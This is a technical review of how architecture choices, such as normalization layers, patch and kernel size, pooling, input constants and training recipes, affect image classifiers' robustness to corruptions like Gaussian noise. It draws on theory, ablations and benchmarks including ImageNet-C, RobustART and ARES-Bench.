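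Suppose that any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data, and that the two features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. Without normalization, each feature gets a weight of 0.5. With normalization, the feature with the smaller standard deviation gets 0.99 and the other gets 0.01. The normalized model's output therefore depends almost entirely on one feature, even when a corruption disturbs that feature.

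An experiment with handwritten digits shows the same tendency. The training images of the digit 3 contained a red and a blue square, and those of the digit 2 did not. The network with BN relied on the squares and failed when they were missing from the test images, while the network without BN also used the shape of the digits.

On ImageNet-C, though, the results do not support removing normalization as a general rule. Fixup's mCE was 0.4 points lower than GN's in ResNet-50, a negligible difference, and 0.6 and 2.2 points higher in the two deeper networks. *Counterbalancing Teacher* gives ImageNet-C results only for a student network that keeps its BN layers.

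### How much of the transformer advantage normalization could explain

Wang and colleagues' ResNet-50 has a corruption error 8.4 points higher than DeiT-S trained with the same recipe. If replacing BN lowered the error by the same 3.4 points in this network, normalization would account for about two fifths of the gap. This estimate is generous because the GN networks were trained with older recipes, and DeiT's recipe includes random contrast changes, the corruption on which GN gained most. A network trained with such changes may have less to gain from GN.

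Strong augmentation does not fully remove the mismatch in BN's statistics. Schneider and colleagues lowered the mCE of a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, which blends several distorted copies of each image, from 65.3 to 51.0 by replacing its BN statistics. GN could therefore still help somewhat under a modern training recipe, but none of these studies measured this.

Other comparisons show that avoiding BN is neither necessary nor sufficient for a convolutional network to match the robustness of transformers. The BiT networks use GN, yet the larger one that Paul and Chen tested has a corruption error about ten points higher than ViT-L/16. Wang and colleagues' Robust-ResNets keep BN and still match or slightly beat DeiT-S.

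The most direct evidence would come from replacing BN with LN in a ConvNeXt-style network and testing it on ImageNet-C before and after. Liu and colleagues made this change while designing ConvNeXt, and clean accuracy rose from 81.4% to 81.5%, but they measured corruption error only for the finished networks. The GN results for ResNets can't substitute for this test, because the LN in ConvNeXt normalizes each position separately, whereas GN averages over the whole image. Training a Robust-ResNet with LN, GN and BN, with several seeds each, would show whether the gain of about three points holds in a modern design.

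## Theory of how noise passes through stems, pooling and attention

Normalization layers can rescale a noisy signal, but they can't separate the noise from it. Layers that combine many positions can remove some of the noise, because independent errors partly cancel. In a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Kim and colleagues proved how much Gaussian noise certain stems and pooling layers let through, to explain patterns they had seen in a survey of 1,174 pretrained models. They also tested these explanations by training ResNets and fine-tuning ViTs. They make no claims about weather corruptions or adversarial attacks. Other researchers have tried to explain a wider range of corruptions through spatial frequency, which describes how rapidly brightness changes across an image.

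### Noise gain of a stem

Suppose that a $k\times k$ kernel $K$ filters an image of $H\times W$ pixels, and that every pixel carries independent noise $\eta$ with standard deviation $\sigma$. The noise gain is the ratio of the average squared noise after the filter to that before it:

$$\gamma(K)=\frac{\mathbb E\,\|K*\eta\|^2}{\sigma^2HW}=\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2$$

The second equality holds because the variances of independent errors add, each multiplied by the square of its weight. An averaging filter has $k^2$ weights of $1/k^2$ each, so its gain is $1/k^2$. This is 1/256 (0.0039) at $k=16$ and 1/1,024 (0.00098) at $k=32$. Doubling the width cuts the noise energy by a factor of 4, or about 6 decibels, and halves the standard deviation. In simulations, Kim and colleagues measured gains of 0.00389 and 0.00097.

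Their theorem extends this to other low-pass filters, which let slow changes in brightness through and weaken rapid ones. Let $\hat K(\omega)$ be the factor by which the kernel scales a wave of frequency $\omega$. The theorem assumes that, for some positive constants $\beta$ and $\delta$,

$$|\hat K(\omega)|\le(1+\beta k\|\omega\|)^{-1-\delta}$$

The noise gain equals the average of $|\hat K(\omega)|^2$ over all frequencies. Grouping the frequencies into rings of radius $r$ turns this average into an integral, which is at most a constant times

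$$\int_0^\infty r\,(1+\beta kr)^{-2-2\delta}\,dr$$

Substituting $u=1+\beta kr$ takes out a factor of $1/(\beta k)^2$ and leaves a finite integral that doesn't depend on $k$, so the gain is at most $C/k^2$ for some constant $C$.

By a related theorem, smoothing an image and then shrinking it by a factor $s$ reduces the noise energy per pixel to roughly $1/s^2$ of its original value. Going from 384 to 224 pixels gives $s\approx1.71$ and leaves about 34% of that energy. This applies only to noise present before the image shrinks, such as camera noise, so a test that adds noise of fixed strength after resizing gives the smaller image no such advantage.

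The stem result also applies to shot noise in smooth parts of an image, where the variance after filtering is roughly the local brightness times the same sum of squared weights. It applies only partly to impulse noise. If a share $q$ of the pixels turn black or white at random, averaging reduces the random error but leaves a bias of $q(\tfrac12-\bar x)$, where $\bar x$ is the patch's brightness from 0 to 1. With $q=0.1$ and $\bar x=0.8$, the average is 0.03 too dark however large the patch is.

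### Trained filters and the signal they discard

The $1/k^2$ rule assumes that $\beta$ and $\delta$ stay the same as the kernel grows, so larger kernels respond to slower changes. Kim and colleagues checked this assumption on averaging and Gaussian kernels, which are low-pass by design, so their check doesn't show that trained stems behave the same way. *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023), a survey, describes the learned filters in ViT's patch embedding as oriented, with weights spread more widely than in AlexNet's early filters. Oriented filters respond to edges or stripes at a particular angle, so they are usually not simple low-pass filters. Noise can still cancel because their weights are widely spread, but a 32-pixel stem that learned only 8-pixel edge detectors would have the noise gain of an 8-pixel stem.

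Noise gain also leaves out the signal. Halving every weight cuts the gain to a quarter but weakens the image just as much, with no benefit to the network. A better measure is the signal-to-noise ratio of a filter $w$ applied to a patch with pixel values $x$:

$$\text{SNR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_ix_i\right)^2}{\sigma^2\sum_i w_i^2}$$

For a uniform patch of brightness $a$, an averaging filter gives a signal-to-noise ratio of $a^2k^2/\sigma^2$, which grows with the patch. For fine stripes that alternate between $a$ and $-a$, it gives zero because the stripes cancel out. A filter with matching stripes gives $a^2k^2/\sigma^2$ again. A large patch therefore helps when the filter matches a pattern that fills it, and the filter need not be low-pass.

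A stem also has many filters, and together they may keep all the noise. A 16×16 colour patch holds 768 numbers, and ViT-B's patch embedding outputs 768, enough to preserve the patch exactly. DeiT-S's outputs only 384, so it must discard some information. Wang and colleagues' ResNets have 96 channels in the first stage. If their stems output the same number, a 4-pixel patch (48 numbers) can pass through intact, while a 16-pixel patch loses seven eighths of its dimensions. Natural images contain mostly slow changes in brightness, so a stem with too few channels would probably drop fine detail, where noise is relatively strong. This could help explain why only the larger patches lowered corruption error in their ablation.

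In the ResNet-50 networks that Kim and colleagues trained on small datasets, wider stem kernels and smaller input images (between 224 and 896 pixels) raised accuracy under noise, as predicted. The datasets cover pets, birds, cars, aircraft and everyday objects (Caltech-101). Each contains 7,000 to 16,000 images, and every result is an average over five seeds. Only the test images had Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 10% to 22% of the brightness range. The errors tended to fall quadratically, though a theorem about noise energy doesn't determine how quickly classification errors should fall.

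### Average against max pooling

ResNet-50 has a max pooling layer in its stem. Suppose that a pooling window covers $n$ positions with clean activations $S_i$ and independent noise $\eta_i$ of standard deviation $\sigma$. The average has no bias, and its noise variance is $\sigma^2/n$. The maximum tends to pick positions where the noise happens to be positive, so on average it is at least as high as the clean maximum:

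$$\mathbb E\big[\max_i(S_i+\eta_i)\big]\ge\max_i S_i$$

The effect is strongest when all the clean activations in the window are equal. The table gives the theoretical errors for this case with $\sigma=1$.

| Window | Mean squared error, average pooling | Bias, max pooling | Mean squared error, max pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 0.25 | 1.03 | 1.55 |
| 3×3 | 0.11 | 1.49 | 2.56 |
| 5×5 | 0.04 | 1.97 | 4.12 |

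In ResNet-50's 3×3 window, the squared error of max pooling is 23 times that of average pooling. The gap is smaller when a single activation stands out, because max pooling then returns that activation with a squared error of $\sigma^2$. Average pooling still has less noise, but it also shrinks the signal. If one of nine positions has the value $a$ and the others are zero, the average is $a/9$ with noise of $\sigma/3$, which gives a signal-to-noise ratio of $a/(3\sigma)$. The ratio for max pooling is about $a/\sigma$ when $a$ is large, three times as high. The theorem compares each pooled value only with its own clean value, so it does not reflect this loss of signal.

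Kim and colleagues replaced the max pooling in ResNet-50's stem with average pooling or nearest-neighbour pooling, which keeps one fixed position from each window. The table shows test accuracy (%) under noise.

| Dataset | Max | Nearest-neighbour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 41.8 | 42.3 | 49.3 |
| Caltech-101 | 57.2 | 56.7 | 60.8 |
| Aircraft | 27.3 | 24.7 | 43.1 |
| Birds | 26.1 | 25.6 | 26.8 |
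| Cars | 42.2 | 46.9 | 51.2 |

Average pooling does best on all five datasets. It also beats max pooling in all ten comparisons in two variants, ResNet-50-D and ResNet-101-D, by 0.4 to 13.3 points. Clean accuracy in those variants differs by at most 1.6 points between the two pooling methods, so most of the larger gains are effective robustness to noise.

Nearest-neighbour pooling fits the theory less well. Its error is always $\sigma^2$, which is lower than that of max pooling in a uniform window, yet max pooling had higher accuracy in 11 of the 15 comparisons across the three networks. Max pooling probably makes up for its extra noise by keeping the strongest activations.

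A wider stem may also let more noise through, as the count of patch dimensions suggests. ResNet-50-C and ResNet-50-S have the same kind of downsampling, but the three stem layers in S have twice as many channels. S was 8.3 to 20.6 points less accurate under noise, a larger loss than nearly any change of pooling caused. Pooling can't explain this gap, although Kim and colleagues describe it as the core difference among the ResNet variants. However, they don't give clean accuracy for these variants, so S may be less accurate even without noise.

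### The input constants of CLIP networks

Before an image reaches the stem, software subtracts a mean $m_c$ from each colour channel and divides by a standard deviation $s_c$. These constants are fixed in advance, unlike the statistics in a normalization layer. If the network's output changes by at most $L$ times any change in its normalized input, then for the whole pipeline $F$,

$$\|F(x+\eta)-F(x)\|\le\frac{L}{\min_c s_c}\,\|\eta\|$$

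Many ViTs trained on labelled images use the "Inception" constants, where every $s_c$ is 0.5. CLIP networks, which learn by matching images to captions, use values of 0.261 to 0.276. The bound for CLIP is therefore $0.5/0.261\approx1.91$ times as large.

Dividing by a smaller number amplifies the image and the noise equally, so the signal-to-noise ratio stays the same. A network could cancel the change by making its first-layer weights 1.91 times smaller. The bound also covers the worst case, which random noise rarely approaches. Experiments are needed to tell whether the constants matter in practice.

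Kim and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/16 from six sets of CLIP weights on the same five datasets, with CLIP's constants and with Inception's. The table shows the gain in test accuracy, in percentage points, from switching to Inception's constants.

| Dataset | Mean gain, clean images | Mean gain, noisy images | Smallest and largest gain, noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 1.1 | 12.2 | 6.5 and 21.6 |
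| Caltech-101 | 3.0 | 8.9 | 4.9 and 12.2 |
| Aircraft | 7.6 | 14.0 | 3.5 and 19.8 |
| Birds | 2.2 | 8.8 | 5.9 and 12.2 |
| Cars | 3.3 | 8.5 | 4.1 and 11.7 |

Accuracy under noise rose in all 30 cases. The largest gain, reported in the paper's abstract, was 21.6 points, from 54.0% to 75.6%. A third set of constants, the usual one for ImageNet, has even smaller values of $s_c$ and gave lower accuracy under noise than CLIP's in 29 of the 30 cases. The results follow the order that the bound predicts.

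The bound explains the size of the effect less well, because it applies equally to every network. When Kim and colleagues made the same switch in two ViTs pretrained on labelled images, accuracy under noise rose by only 0.3 to 2.4 points. Something about CLIP's weights must make its networks more sensitive to input scale. On the aircraft photographs, more than half of CLIP's average gain also appears on clean images, so the constants affect how well fine-tuning works as well as how the network handles noise. Even with Inception's constants, all six CLIP networks remained less accurate on noisy pet photographs than the two supervised ViTs.

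They also tried replacing CLIP's weights with those of a supervised ViT, one part at a time. The best replacement raised accuracy on noisy pet photographs from 58.4% to 63.8%, while changing the constants raised it to 70.2%. Their table lists the 70.2% under Inception's constants, but the main results list the same figures under CLIP's constants and 77.3% under Inception's. The table's label is probably a mistake, in which case the constants matter even more relative to the weights than the table suggests.

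### Self-attention as smoothing

Attention also averages over positions. Park and Kim (2022), in *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, describe it as trainable spatial smoothing. Its positive weights make each output an average of the values, whereas a convolution can have negative weights and sharpen differences. If the values carry independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and the attention weights $A_{ij}$ stay fixed, the noise variance of output $i$ is

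$$\sigma^2\sum_jA_{ij}^2$$

If the patches carry independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, attending equally to all 196 patches reduces the variance to $\sigma^2/196$, but putting 90% of the weight on one patch leaves at least $0.81\sigma^2$. The concentrated attention that Guo and colleagues found in transformers would therefore remove little noise. Noise also changes the attention weights, and the residual connection adds back the input without averaging it.

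*Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (2022) proves that every softmax attention matrix is a low-pass filter, whatever the queries and keys, and so is any product of such matrices. Intuitively, each output lies between the smallest and largest inputs, so repeated mixing makes the tokens more alike. The theorem does not cover the MLPs and residual connections around the attention matrices.

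Park and Kim measured the strength of rapid changes across the grid in a ViT's feature maps. Attention layers usually reduced these changes and MLPs increased them, but in the early layers attention increased them too. Park and Kim also added noise from one narrow frequency band at a time and found that ResNet was vulnerable to high-frequency noise and ViT to low-frequency noise. Chen and colleagues later found the same pattern. However, their convolutional RepLKNet, which has 31×31 kernels, resisted noise across most of the frequency range, so not every convolutional network is vulnerable to high-frequency noise.

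Park and Kim also compared attention windows of 3×3 and 5×5 positions on small images. The two had similar clean error, but the 5×5 window was significantly more robust on CIFAR-100-C, the corrupted version of a 100-class dataset, possibly because it averages over more positions.

Their claim that a few attention blocks make a ResNet more accurate is less certain. *Machine Learning State-of-the-Art with Uncertainties* (2022) added estimated error bars to one of their graphs and found that the gains may be indistinguishable from chance.

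### Noise, blur and fog as frequencies

The frequency account extends to other corruptions through the difference $\Delta=C(X)-X$ between a corrupted image $C(X)$ and the original $X$. A linear stem changes its output by $K*\Delta$, so a low-pass stem suppresses the parts of $\Delta$ that vary rapidly. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) measured $\Delta$ for each corruption on CIFAR-10 images. Compared with natural images, noise and many kinds of blur have more of their energy at high frequencies, while fog and contrast changes have more at low ones. A low-pass network should therefore cope better with noise and blur but gain nothing on fog or contrast. Blur gives the network nothing to average out, but it does little harm when it removes detail that the network already filters out.

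Yin and colleagues tested this by putting a low-pass filter in front of a convolutional network. Accuracy rose under noise and blur and fell under fog and contrast, as predicted. Training on noisy images or adversarial attacks produced the same trade-off. They cite an earlier result in which adversarial training lowered accuracy under the most severe contrast change from 85.7% to 55.3%. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) likewise reports marked losses on fog alongside better robustness to Gaussian noise. A low-pass bias also lowers accuracy on clean images, because fine detail helps identify objects. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) reports considerable losses on clean images when training removes high-frequency features.

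Two corruptions with the same average frequency content can affect a network very differently. Yin and colleagues trained a network on images containing random noise with the same average frequency content as fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency noise but less accurate on fog itself, where accuracy fell from 96.1% to 90.9% at the mildest severity and from 74.3% to 46.3% at the most severe. This may be because fog has a spatial structure that the random noise lacks.

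The predictions also hold only partly for whole transformers. If attention makes ViT a low-pass network, ViT should beat a convolutional network on noise and blur and do worse on fog and contrast. In Paul and Chen's comparison, ViT-B/16 beat the equally accurate BiT on blur and lost on contrast, as predicted, but it also lost on noise and won on the weather corruptions, which include fog. Attention may still smooth out some noise, but smoothing can't be the main reason the two networks' errors differ across corruptions.

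### Frequency measures as predictors of robustness

In *Models Out Of Line* (2022), Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether a network's sensitivity to frequency content predicts its accuracy under corruption. The Fourier transform of an image has amplitudes, which give the strength of each wave, and phases, which carry most of the layout and edges. The researchers kept an image's phases and moved its amplitudes towards those of another image in 100 steps. They recorded where along this path the predicted class first changed and what share of the variation in the predictions was rapid.

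The study covered 33 versions of CLIP networks and 33 other ImageNet networks. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variance in corrupted accuracy across networks that a linear fit to each measure explains. Values for CLIP networks are before the slash, and values for the others are after it.

| Corruption | Clean accuracy | Step at which the class changes | Share of rapid variation |
|---|---|---|---|
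| Contrast | 0.60 / 0.60 | 0.91 / 0.85 | 0.95 / 0.06 |
| Defocus blur | 0.64 / 0.81 | 0.92 / 0.82 | 0.95 / 0.03 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.68 / 0.65 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.90 / 0.14 |

The step at which the class changes predicts accuracy better than clean accuracy does in all six cases. This holds for contrast as well as for noise and blur, so the step seems to measure general stability more than a low-pass bias. The share of rapid variation predicts accuracy for CLIP networks but hardly at all for the others. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues conclude that no single measure is consistently best, and they stress that their evidence is correlational.

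In CIFAR-10 experiments on pruned networks, clean accuracy explained 89% to 97% of the differences between networks under changed brightness, 39% to 63% under defocus blur and only 10% to 47% under Gaussian noise. Clean accuracy is thus a poor guide to noise robustness in these networks. Architecture also had an influence. Without data augmentation, two convolutional networks without residual connections had more effective robustness than ResNet-18 on several mid- and high-frequency corruptions. With augmentation, the differences between the architectures shrank.

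## Surveys of pretrained models and exhaustive architecture sets

Training one network on ImageNet can take days, so an ablation rarely covers more than a few dozen designs. A survey can cover a thousand because it tests networks that other people have already trained. But these networks differ in training data, recipe and image size as well as architecture. If networks with large patches also tend to be trained with stronger augmentation, a survey will link large patches to low error even if patch size has no effect.

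Adding more networks reduces random error but not this bias. Many networks in a model zoo also come from the same few families and share a training recipe, so a thousand models amount to far fewer independent observations. Training alone can have a large effect. Among the ViT-B/16 checkpoints for 224-pixel images that Kim and colleagues tested, accuracy under noise ranges from 57% to 75%.

Surveys can still show whether a pattern holds across many families. They also contain pairs of networks that differ in little besides one design choice, and comparing such a pair is close to an ablation.

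### Rank difference as a robustness score

Kim and colleagues measured the ImageNet accuracy of 1,174 pretrained models from the timm library before and after adding Gaussian noise. The noise was severe, with a standard deviation of 20% to 44% of the brightness range, compared with 26% and 38% for the two strongest levels of Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C.

They ranked all the models by accuracy on clean images and again on noisy images, with rank 1 as the best. Each model's score is its rank difference:

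$$\text{RankDiff}_i=\text{rank}_{\text{noise}}(i)-\text{rank}_{\text{clean}}(i)$$

A model that moves from 50th to 20th place scores −30, and more negative scores are interpreted as better robustness. Larger patches help by this score. The table shows three versions of ViT-B, all pretrained on ImageNet-21K and tested on 224-pixel images.

| Patch size (pixels) | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under noise (%) | Drop (points) | Clean rank | Rank under noise | Rank difference |
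|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.8 | 73.5 | 12.3 | 145 | 118 | −27 |
| 16 | 84.5 | 71.2 | 13.3 | 257 | 192 | −65 |
| 32 | 80.7 | 65.3 | 15.4 | 719 | 392 | −327 |

The network with 32-pixel patches has by far the best rank difference, but it is the least accurate under noise and loses the most accuracy when noise is added. Kim and colleagues recommend it as an example of a robust ViT-B, although the 8-pixel version is 8.2 percentage points more accurate on the noisy images.

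The score favours networks with low clean accuracy because they have more room to rise. The 8-pixel network starts in 145th place and can gain at most 144 places, while the 32-pixel network can gain 718. One point of accuracy also spans about 110 places near 80% on clean images but only about 22 near 60% under noise, so losing a point on both kinds of image improves a network's score.

Two networks that lose almost the same amount of accuracy can get very different scores. Two versions of ViT-S pretrained on ImageNet-21K, with patches of 16 and 32 pixels, lose 19.0 and 18.9 points, but their rank differences are −165 and −443.

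Some of this is regression towards the middle, which happens whenever two rankings agree imperfectly. If the correlation between the two rankings is $r$ and the relationship is linear, a model with clean rank $R$ among $N$ models has an expected rank difference of

$$-(1-r)\left(R-\frac{N+1}{2}\right)$$

With $r=0.7$, chosen only for illustration, a model with a clean rank of 1,075 and no special robustness would have an expected rank difference of −146. One of the ViT-B/32 networks, trained only on ImageNet, has that clean rank and a rank difference of −506.

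Kim and colleagues justify the score by assuming that model $i$'s accuracy falls almost linearly with noise strength $\tau$, from $p_i$ at a rate $\rho_i$. Two models then swap places at

$$\tau^*_{ij}=\frac{p_i-p_j}{\rho_i-\rho_j}$$

and the rank difference counts the net number of swaps. This is correct, but the number of swaps depends on how many models start above and below, and therefore on $p_i$ as well as $\rho_i$. They advise comparing the scores of paired architectures instead of reading them as absolute values. That doesn't solve the problem when the paired networks differ in clean accuracy, as these do.

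### Patch size at equal computation

Kim and colleagues based their conclusions about patch size and resolution on a table of 29 ViTs. Nine pairs in the table differ in patch size but share a network size, image size and recipe label. In all nine, the model with the larger patch has the better rank difference but lower accuracy under noise. Its accuracy drops less than the other model's in four pairs and more in five.

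This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues' ablation, where larger patches lowered corruption error. But they kept computation constant by adding blocks, while a ViT with larger patches and no other change does far less computation. A fairer comparison pairs each network with one that has twice the width and twice the patch side length. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the computation per patch, and doubling the side length leaves a quarter as many patches, so the two networks need similar computation.

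| Networks compared | Pretraining | Image size (pixels) | Clean accuracy, P16 / P32 (%) | Accuracy under noise, P16 / P32 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Ti/16 and ViT-S/32 | ImageNet-21K | 224 | 75.5 / 76.0 | 40.3 / 57.1 |
| ViT-Ti/16 and ViT-S/32 | ImageNet-21K | 384 | 78.4 / 80.5 | 30.5 / 57.3 |
| ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/32 | ImageNet-21K | 224 | 81.4 / 80.7 | 62.4 / 65.3 |
| ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/32 | ImageNet-21K | 384 | 83.8 / 83.4 | 62.3 / 63.7 |
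| ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/32 | none | 224 | 78.8 / 74.9 | 59.2 / 58.4 |
| ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/32 | none | 384 | 81.1 / 78.8 | 56.6 / 59.7 |

Under noise, the wider network with 32-pixel patches is more accurate in five of the six comparisons. In the sixth, it is only 0.8 points less accurate, even though its clean accuracy is 3.9 points lower. At equal computation, larger patches are therefore associated with better effective robustness in the survey, as in the ablation, at least to Gaussian noise.

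The 17-point gap between ViT-Ti/16 and ViT-S/32 is too large to attribute to patch size without a matched training run. The wider networks have about four times as many weights, and width itself could protect against noise. The networks may also have been trained differently, since the recipe label refers to a study that tried many combinations of augmentation and regularization.

### Image size

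The evidence on image size is stronger. Twelve pairs in the same table compare a ViT on 224- or 256-pixel images with a counterpart on 384-pixel images. The larger images raise clean accuracy in all 12 pairs, by 2.3 points on average. But accuracy under noise falls in nine of them, so the conclusion doesn't depend on rank difference.

The median change in accuracy under noise is −0.3 points, but ViT-Ti/16 loses 9.8 points and the original ViT-B/16 loses 6.0. Accuracy under noise rises in three pairs, by at most 1.2 points. Larger images therefore bring almost no benefit under strong noise, despite requiring about three times as much computation, and they substantially reduce accuracy in a few networks.

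Shrinking an image averages its noise, which could explain the effect, but only if the noise was there before the shrinking. Kim and colleagues don't specify the order in their description of the set-up. The effect may also be limited to noise, since on all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions larger images helped most of Yu and colleagues' CAFormers and harmed most of their ConvFormers.

### CLIP weights and one extra normalization layer

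Rank difference also exaggerates the weakness of CLIP networks. Four CLIP versions of ViT-B/16, fine-tuned on ImageNet, have rank differences of +74 to +158, while four versions trained on labelled images have rank differences of −375 to −65. But the CLIP networks classify 67.1% to 71.2% of the noisy images correctly, within the range of 60.9% to 74.5% for the other four.

CLIP still does worse under noise when clean accuracy is about equal. One supervised network has 85.1% accuracy on clean images and 74.5% under noise, while one CLIP network has 85.3% and 67.1%. This 7.4-point gap is substantial, but it depends on which supervised checkpoint is chosen.

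While looking for the cause of CLIP's weakness to Gaussian noise, Kim and colleagues tested the extra layer normalization that CLIP's ViTs have between the patch embedding and the first transformer block. They trained ViTs on ImageNet with and without it. The extra layer raised top-five accuracy from 93.8% to 94.1% on clean images and from 69.0% to 76.1% under noise, so it can't explain CLIP's weakness and seems to help. The gain under noise is large for a single layer, but they report no repeated runs and tested only Gaussian noise.

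### RobustART and the choice of a common recipe

Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) trained the networks in their RobustART benchmark themselves, which avoids the main weakness of downloaded models. The benchmark covers 49 published architectures from 15 families, including ResNets, ViTs, Swin and MLP-Mixers. They trained every network on ImageNet for 100 epochs with light augmentation (cropping, flipping and colour changes). They used AdamW for the transformers and Mixers and SGD for the convolutional networks, because transformers can fail to train with SGD.

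The benchmark adds 1,200 networks sampled from three supernets, one based on MobileNetV3 and two on ResNet. A supernet is a large network trained so that many smaller networks cut out of it, called subnets, also work. Tang and colleagues sampled 600 subnets to study overall size. For the other 600, they varied one factor at a time (image size, kernel size, depth, or how much each block widens its channels), with 50 subnets per factor from each supernet.

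They conclude that at similar size, convolutional networks are more robust to corruption than transformers, and transformers are more robust than MLP-Mixers. ResNeXt-101, a wide ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 perform best on ImageNet-C. This contradicts Bai and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, who found that DeiT-S had a much lower corruption error than ResNet-50.

The training recipe largely explains the contradiction. With light augmentation and 100 epochs of training, ViT-B/16 reaches only 66.7% clean accuracy, while the similarly sized DeiT-B reaches 81.8% with its own 300-epoch recipe. ResNet-50 reaches 76.3% in RobustART, close to its usual accuracy. A common recipe can therefore favour convolutional networks, just as DeiT's can favour transformers.

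Tang and colleagues also tested 11 training techniques on a few architectures each, and their results show how easily the order changes. They label the ImageNet-C scores as 1 − mCE, but the scores are almost certainly plain accuracy. If the label were correct, ResNet-50's score of 41.4 would mean an mCE of 58.6, far below the standard 76.7. The score is much closer to ResNet-50's usual plain accuracy of about 39%.

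| Network | Change to the common recipe | ImageNet-C accuracy before / after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | AugMix | 41.4 / 44.3 |
| ResNet-50 | pretraining on ImageNet-21K | 41.4 / 42.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | dropout | 30.0 / 40.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | a recipe designed for ViTs | 30.0 / 41.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | pretraining on ImageNet-21K | 30.0 / 50.2 |
| Mixer-B/16 | AugMix | 26.6 / 40.3 |
| MobileNetV3, widened 1.4 times | AdamW instead of SGD | 30.2 / 36.5 |

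With a training recipe designed for ViTs, ViT-B/16 matches ResNet-50, and with ImageNet-21K pretraining it leads by 7.5 points. RobustART's ranking of architecture families applies to one recipe and would probably change under another.

The same caution applies to Swin. Tang and colleagues found it more robust to natural shifts than ViT and suggested that its local windows and shrinking grid make it behave like a convolutional network. But in Wang and colleagues' comparison, which used stronger training, Swin-T's corruption error was 5.6 points higher than DeiT-S's. Built-in locality may help most when augmentation is weak, because a plain ViT then has to learn locality from too little data.

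Comparisons within a family are more reliable. Larger networks were more robust in most families, except for lightweight ones such as MobileNetV2, MobileNetV3 and ShuffleNetV2. Subnets that were larger overall also tended to do better on natural shifts.

Kernel size had no clear effect on corruption results in the subnets, which conflicts with the ablations by Wang and colleagues and Lau and colleagues. Two differences in method could have hidden an effect. Tang and colleagues summed the kernel sizes over all stages, so different networks can have the same total. The subnets also share weights within a supernet, which makes those weights a compromise among them, whereas the ablations trained a separate network for each kernel size. Image size and depth had no clear effect on corruption results either, though larger images lowered accuracy under attack.

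### ARES-Bench and the best available recipe

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) present ARES-Bench in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*. They take the opposite approach to RobustART, criticizing its shared training recipe for leaving the networks well short of their best performance. Their 55 ImageNet models include convolutional networks and transformers with four kinds of training: ordinary supervised training, pretraining on larger datasets, self-supervised learning (which needs no labels) and adversarial training. They test each model against adversarial attacks and on ten datasets, scoring ImageNet-C by the usual mCE.

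This design is better suited to finding a strong network than to explaining why it is strong. The study's main finding on natural shifts is that pretraining on more data or by self-supervised learning improves robustness significantly. Tang and colleagues also found that pretraining on ImageNet-21K improves robustness, far more for ViT-B/16 than for ResNet-50. Any advantage transformers show in a collection of pretrained models may therefore arise partly because they benefit more from extra data.

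The two benchmarks give different results on adversarial training. Liu, Dong and colleagues report that it lowers accuracy on most shifted datasets for a given architecture. In RobustART, a scheme that appears to mix clean and attacked images raised ViT-B/16's ImageNet-C accuracy from 30.0% to 42.3%. A milder version raised it from 41.5% to 48.5% with the ViT recipe. The effect probably depends on both how strong the attacks are and how weak the starting recipe is.

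ARES-Bench also plots accuracy at each severity instead of relying only on an average. To show why this is needed, Liu, Dong and colleagues cite two earlier studies that used attacks of different strengths and disagreed about whether transformers resist attacks better than convolutional networks. Studies of corruptions can disagree in the same way when one network does better at mild severities and another at severe ones.

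### CLIP backbones trained on the same data

Comparing the image encoders that OpenAI released with CLIP partly avoids differences in training data, since OpenAI trained them all on the same 400 million image-text pairs. In *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) compared seven versions on six tasks without fine-tuning. Each network chose the class description that best matched the image. The language model GPT-4o chose suitable corruptions for each task from a fixed list, such as rain for driving and clouds for satellite images.

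They divide errors by those of CLIP's ViT-L/14 instead of AlexNet's, so an mCE of 1.00 means corruption error equal to that network's. Clean accuracy is averaged over classes.

| Task | ViT-B/16, clean accuracy (%) / mCE | ViT-B/32, clean accuracy (%) / mCE | ViT-L/14 with QuickGELU, mCE | ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 74 / 1.01 | 82 / 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Food | 81 / 1.25 | 71 / 1.51 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
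| Manufacturing | 65 / 0.98 | 61 / 1.10 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Medical images | 78 / 1.38 | 81 / 1.32 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Faces | 66 / 1.22 | 70 / 1.11 | 1.20 | 0.97 |
| Satellite images | 80 / 1.23 | 75 / 1.40 | 0.84 | 0.92 |

Networks with 16-pixel patches do better on three tasks, and networks with 32-pixel patches do better on three others. On every task, the network with the higher clean accuracy also has the lower mCE, so there is no sign that patch size affects robustness separately. As in the nine pairs from timm, the network with larger patches needs much less computation.

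ViT-B/16 has a lower mCE than ResNet-50 on all six tasks. This agrees with the ablations, where ViT's overall design helped. But the ViT is also more accurate on clean images in most tasks, and the two networks differ in nearly every part. On manufacturing images, ResNet-101 has a lower mCE than ViT-B/16 (0.83 against 0.98).

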